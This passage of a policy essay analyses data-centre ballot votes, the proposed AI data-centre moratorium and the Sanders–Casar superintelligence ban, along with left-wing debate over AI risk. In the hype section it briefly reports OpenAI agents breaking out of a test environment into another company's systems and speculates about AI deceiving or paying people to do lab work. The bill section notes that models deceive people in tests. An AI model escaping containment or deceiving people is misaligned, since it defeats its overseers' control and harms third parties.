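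This wouldn't add a competitor to the race, but it would change how Google's AI work is funded. Google can pay for much of it from advertising. An independent AI company would need outside investors and paying customers, as OpenAI does, and so would be more exposed to the pressure the left blames for the race. It would probably also have less money, which in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model delays AGI but doesn't always make it safer.

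Splitting a developer in two adds a racer, which does less harm when there are already many. With enmity at 1 and no team's capability known, a third team raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 per cent, while a sixth raises it only from 80 to 83. The race models therefore give a strong reason not to break up a duopoly, but a weaker reason not to break up a company when half a dozen are already close to the frontier.

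Critics of monopoly can answer that smaller companies would have less power to block a law that applied to all of them. That advantage might be worth three percentage points. But the British mill owners who fought the Factory Acts ran many separate firms, and they still organised well enough to delay and weaken the law for years.

### Votes against data centres

Local campaigns against data centres have gone further than any plan to change who owns AI. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the side that wanted limits won 40. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of certain developments. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts 27 measures against data centres that passed and 13 in their favour that failed. Five of the 27 were complete bans and twelve were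 partial bans. Nine of the 40 results were not binding.

State elections may matter more. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Democrats who campaigned against the building boom won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. The next governor of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, wants a moratorium until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. The paper also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45 per cent of planned American capacity.

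Communities stopped 16 projects in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier, and McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, values them at $64 billion. At that rate, cancellations would total $256 billion a year, about 18 per cent of the $1.4 trillion that Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend on AI annually. If none of this capacity moved elsewhere and total computing power would otherwise double every year, a stock of computers 18 per cent smaller would be about three and a half months behind schedule. If all the planned capacity in Goldman's 45 per cent disappeared, the delay would be about ten months under the same assumptions.

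That is close to the year or two that Amodei wants, and no company would have to trust another to get it. But much of the capacity would move elsewhere. Davis and Olson (2026), in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*, report that construction "surges on" although American communities passed 173 moratoriums in June 2026, compared with eight a year earlier. Developers that already have large data centres would also gain an advantage over those that don't, and Chinese developers would face no restriction at all. AI systems can also find better training methods without new data centres.

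Most opponents of data centres don't want to slow AI research either. Khanna (2026), in *The great data centre slowdown has begun*, lists their complaints as electricity bills, water, pollution and generous deals that officials made without consulting the public. A company could address most of these by building its own power station and recycling its water. One successful measure, in Perry, Ohio, only requires developers seeking certain tax breaks to offer financial guarantees. Khanna expects the boom to continue, but more slowly and at greater cost.

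A federal bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez addresses the race more directly. It would forbid building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed a law on AI safety. It would also stop exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable laws, so companies could not simply build abroad. The industry now benefits when Congress does nothing, but under this bill each month without a law would cost it money. The industry would then probably lobby for a weak law instead of none. Ocasio-Cortez mentions surveillance, sexual deepfakes and electricity bills in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), and a law could deal with all of those without slowing frontier research.

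Investors may slow construction before Congress does. Share prices fell by about $3 trillion in early November, and Trump blamed the Democrats' victories. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) says that AI shares had already been falling for weeks because investors doubted that AI would bring in enough revenue. In October the research firm Gartner had estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure by 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion from it. If expected profit drives the race, such doubts should slow it. But Anthropic's record share sale later in November showed that a leading company could still raise money.

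### Is the danger hype?

Some people on the left who campaign against data centres think the talk of catastrophe is false, an argument Leigh Phillips describes in Jacobin. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the companies selling it. Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna apply this to AI in their book *The AI Con* (2025), which presents language models as elaborate autocomplete. The magazine publisher Nathan Robinson asks how AI would kill everyone, and whether a robot would have to set up a secret laboratory.

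Phillips admits that the sceptics have reasons for doubt. Much of Silicon Valley promised great things from cryptocurrency and the Metaverse, and earlier predictions of doom, from overpopulation to the millennium bug, didn't come true. But he points out that the boy who cried wolf did eventually meet a real one, and that false alarms are dangerous because people stop listening. He wants the left to revise its view as the evidence changes.

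The evidence has changed in his favour. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and into another company's computers, which was dangerous whether or not they understood anything. Robinson's question is fair, since nobody can predict exactly how a catastrophe would unfold. But an AI wouldn't need its own robots if it could persuade, pay or deceive people into doing the laboratory work. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, adds that people have already used AI to create new viruses.

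Talk of AI's dangers does not always help the companies. It helped OpenAI and Anthropic recruit idealistic staff, but it has also led two members of Congress to propose prison sentences for people who build superintelligence.

Whether the left should want a slower race depends on whether the sceptics are right. A public laboratory could run on its own wind farms, pay writers for their work, share its profits and still build a superintelligence that it can't control. It would meet most of the sceptics' demands, but for Phillips the main problem would remain. If the sceptics are right, the left should concentrate on who owns AI, who pays for it and whose jobs it takes. These concerns are good reasons to restrain the companies, but they don't require a limit on how capable the models become.

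The worriers and the critics can still work together for a while. The Jacobin review of Garrison Lovely's book notes that both want to restrain the industry, for different reasons and on different terms. It also notes that the critics agree with the accelerationists that hypothetical threats shouldn't decide today's policy. An alliance against data centres might therefore split over a law on superintelligence.

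### What workers could refuse to do

In his essay, as Jacobin presents it, Phillips counts on unions as well as the state. Researchers are the workers with the most power over the speed of the race. In 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave, which was enough to bring Altman back, and a similar threat could presumably stop a training run.

A strike at one company would mainly help its rivals, so researchers face a multipolar trap of their own. But American law has largely exempted unions from antitrust rules since the 1930s, so researchers at several companies might be able to jointly refuse work where their employers couldn't lawfully agree to slow down. The exemption has limits, and no court has applied it to a strike over AI safety. Many researchers also own shares that a long strike would make less valuable.

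Other workers have different interests. Electricians and builders earn money from data centres, and Jacobin warns the left against calling them class traitors. Workers whose jobs AI threatens can make the technology less profitable. After a 148-day strike in 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI. If many unions won such terms, better AI systems would earn less, and the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model would accept a slower pace at a lower level of danger. The screenwriters' contract alone is far too small to have that effect.

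### The Sanders and Casar bill

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the bill on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would then have to submit their plans before development and get approval before public release. Casar said the pause would not cover all AI.

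Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers more than its title suggests. It defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. That covers AGI, which OpenAI exists to build. The bill would also ban systems with what it calls precursor characteristics, such as the ability to deceive people or modify their own functions. Current models already deceive people in tests, so the department would have to decide how much deception to allow or make companies withdraw models they sell now.

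The penalties are up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. These would deter a developer far better than liability for a catastrophe. In the earlier example, a company worth $1 trillion earned $10 billion from an early release, and its own expected loss was only $1 billion. If the law dissolved companies for releasing models without approval, even a one-in-fifty chance of being caught would cost it $20 billion on average. But a government might hesitate to dissolve a company that many businesses depended on, especially if a public fund owned half of it.

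Sanders and Casar's reasons combine the two accounts. In their announcement, they promise to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". They also list promises by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to halt development under certain conditions. The bill would hold all three companies to these promises at once, which someone who blames coordination failure would also want.

Some of the bill's supporters care only about the second half of the announcement's phrase. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes two who work for AI companies, neither of whom mentioned oligarchs. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly, and said "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks the present course will most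 likely end in existential catastrophe. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

Supporters with such different reasons would probably disagree once the pause ended. If the department found a new model safe, the researchers would have little reason to keep it off the market, while socialists might still object to its owner's power or to the jobs it would replace.

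The bill tells the government to seek an agreement with China and to use export controls, but the pause would begin before any agreement. Casar said that some people, including some in the industry, object to this. The new department could take a long time to write its rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in July 2010, did not issue its main mortgage rules until January 2013. If Chinese developers kept up their present pace, their best open-weight model would reach the current American level in about three months.

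Sanders cites Ronald Reagan, who negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. That example supports seeking a treaty more than it supports pausing without one. Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, the Americans kept testing, and he resumed in February 1987. The treaty on medium-range missiles, signed that December, bound both sides. A pause on AI without a treaty could work better if Chinese leaders came to fear losing control of AI as much as Sanders does, or if Chinese developers relied heavily on copying American models.

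The bill has little chance of passing for now. Republicans control the present Congress, and no progress has been reported since the sponsors unveiled the bill, which did not yet have a number. It will lapse unless it is enacted before that Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The Democrats gained ground in November, but Trump could veto a ban until he leaves office in January 2029.

A future Congress would also face opposition from the companies and their creditors. A pause that let Anthropic go on selling its existing models would not reduce what it owes for computing in the coming year, which is more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic and its suppliers would have strong reason to seek a shorter pause, whether a law or a treaty imposed it. Sanders's two plans make a pause harder to maintain, because the fund's payments depend on the growth that the ban would prevent.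 Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill does not mention the companies' debts. If the law postponed the companies' payments to suppliers and creditors for as long as the pause lasted, the companies would lose their most urgent reason to fight it.
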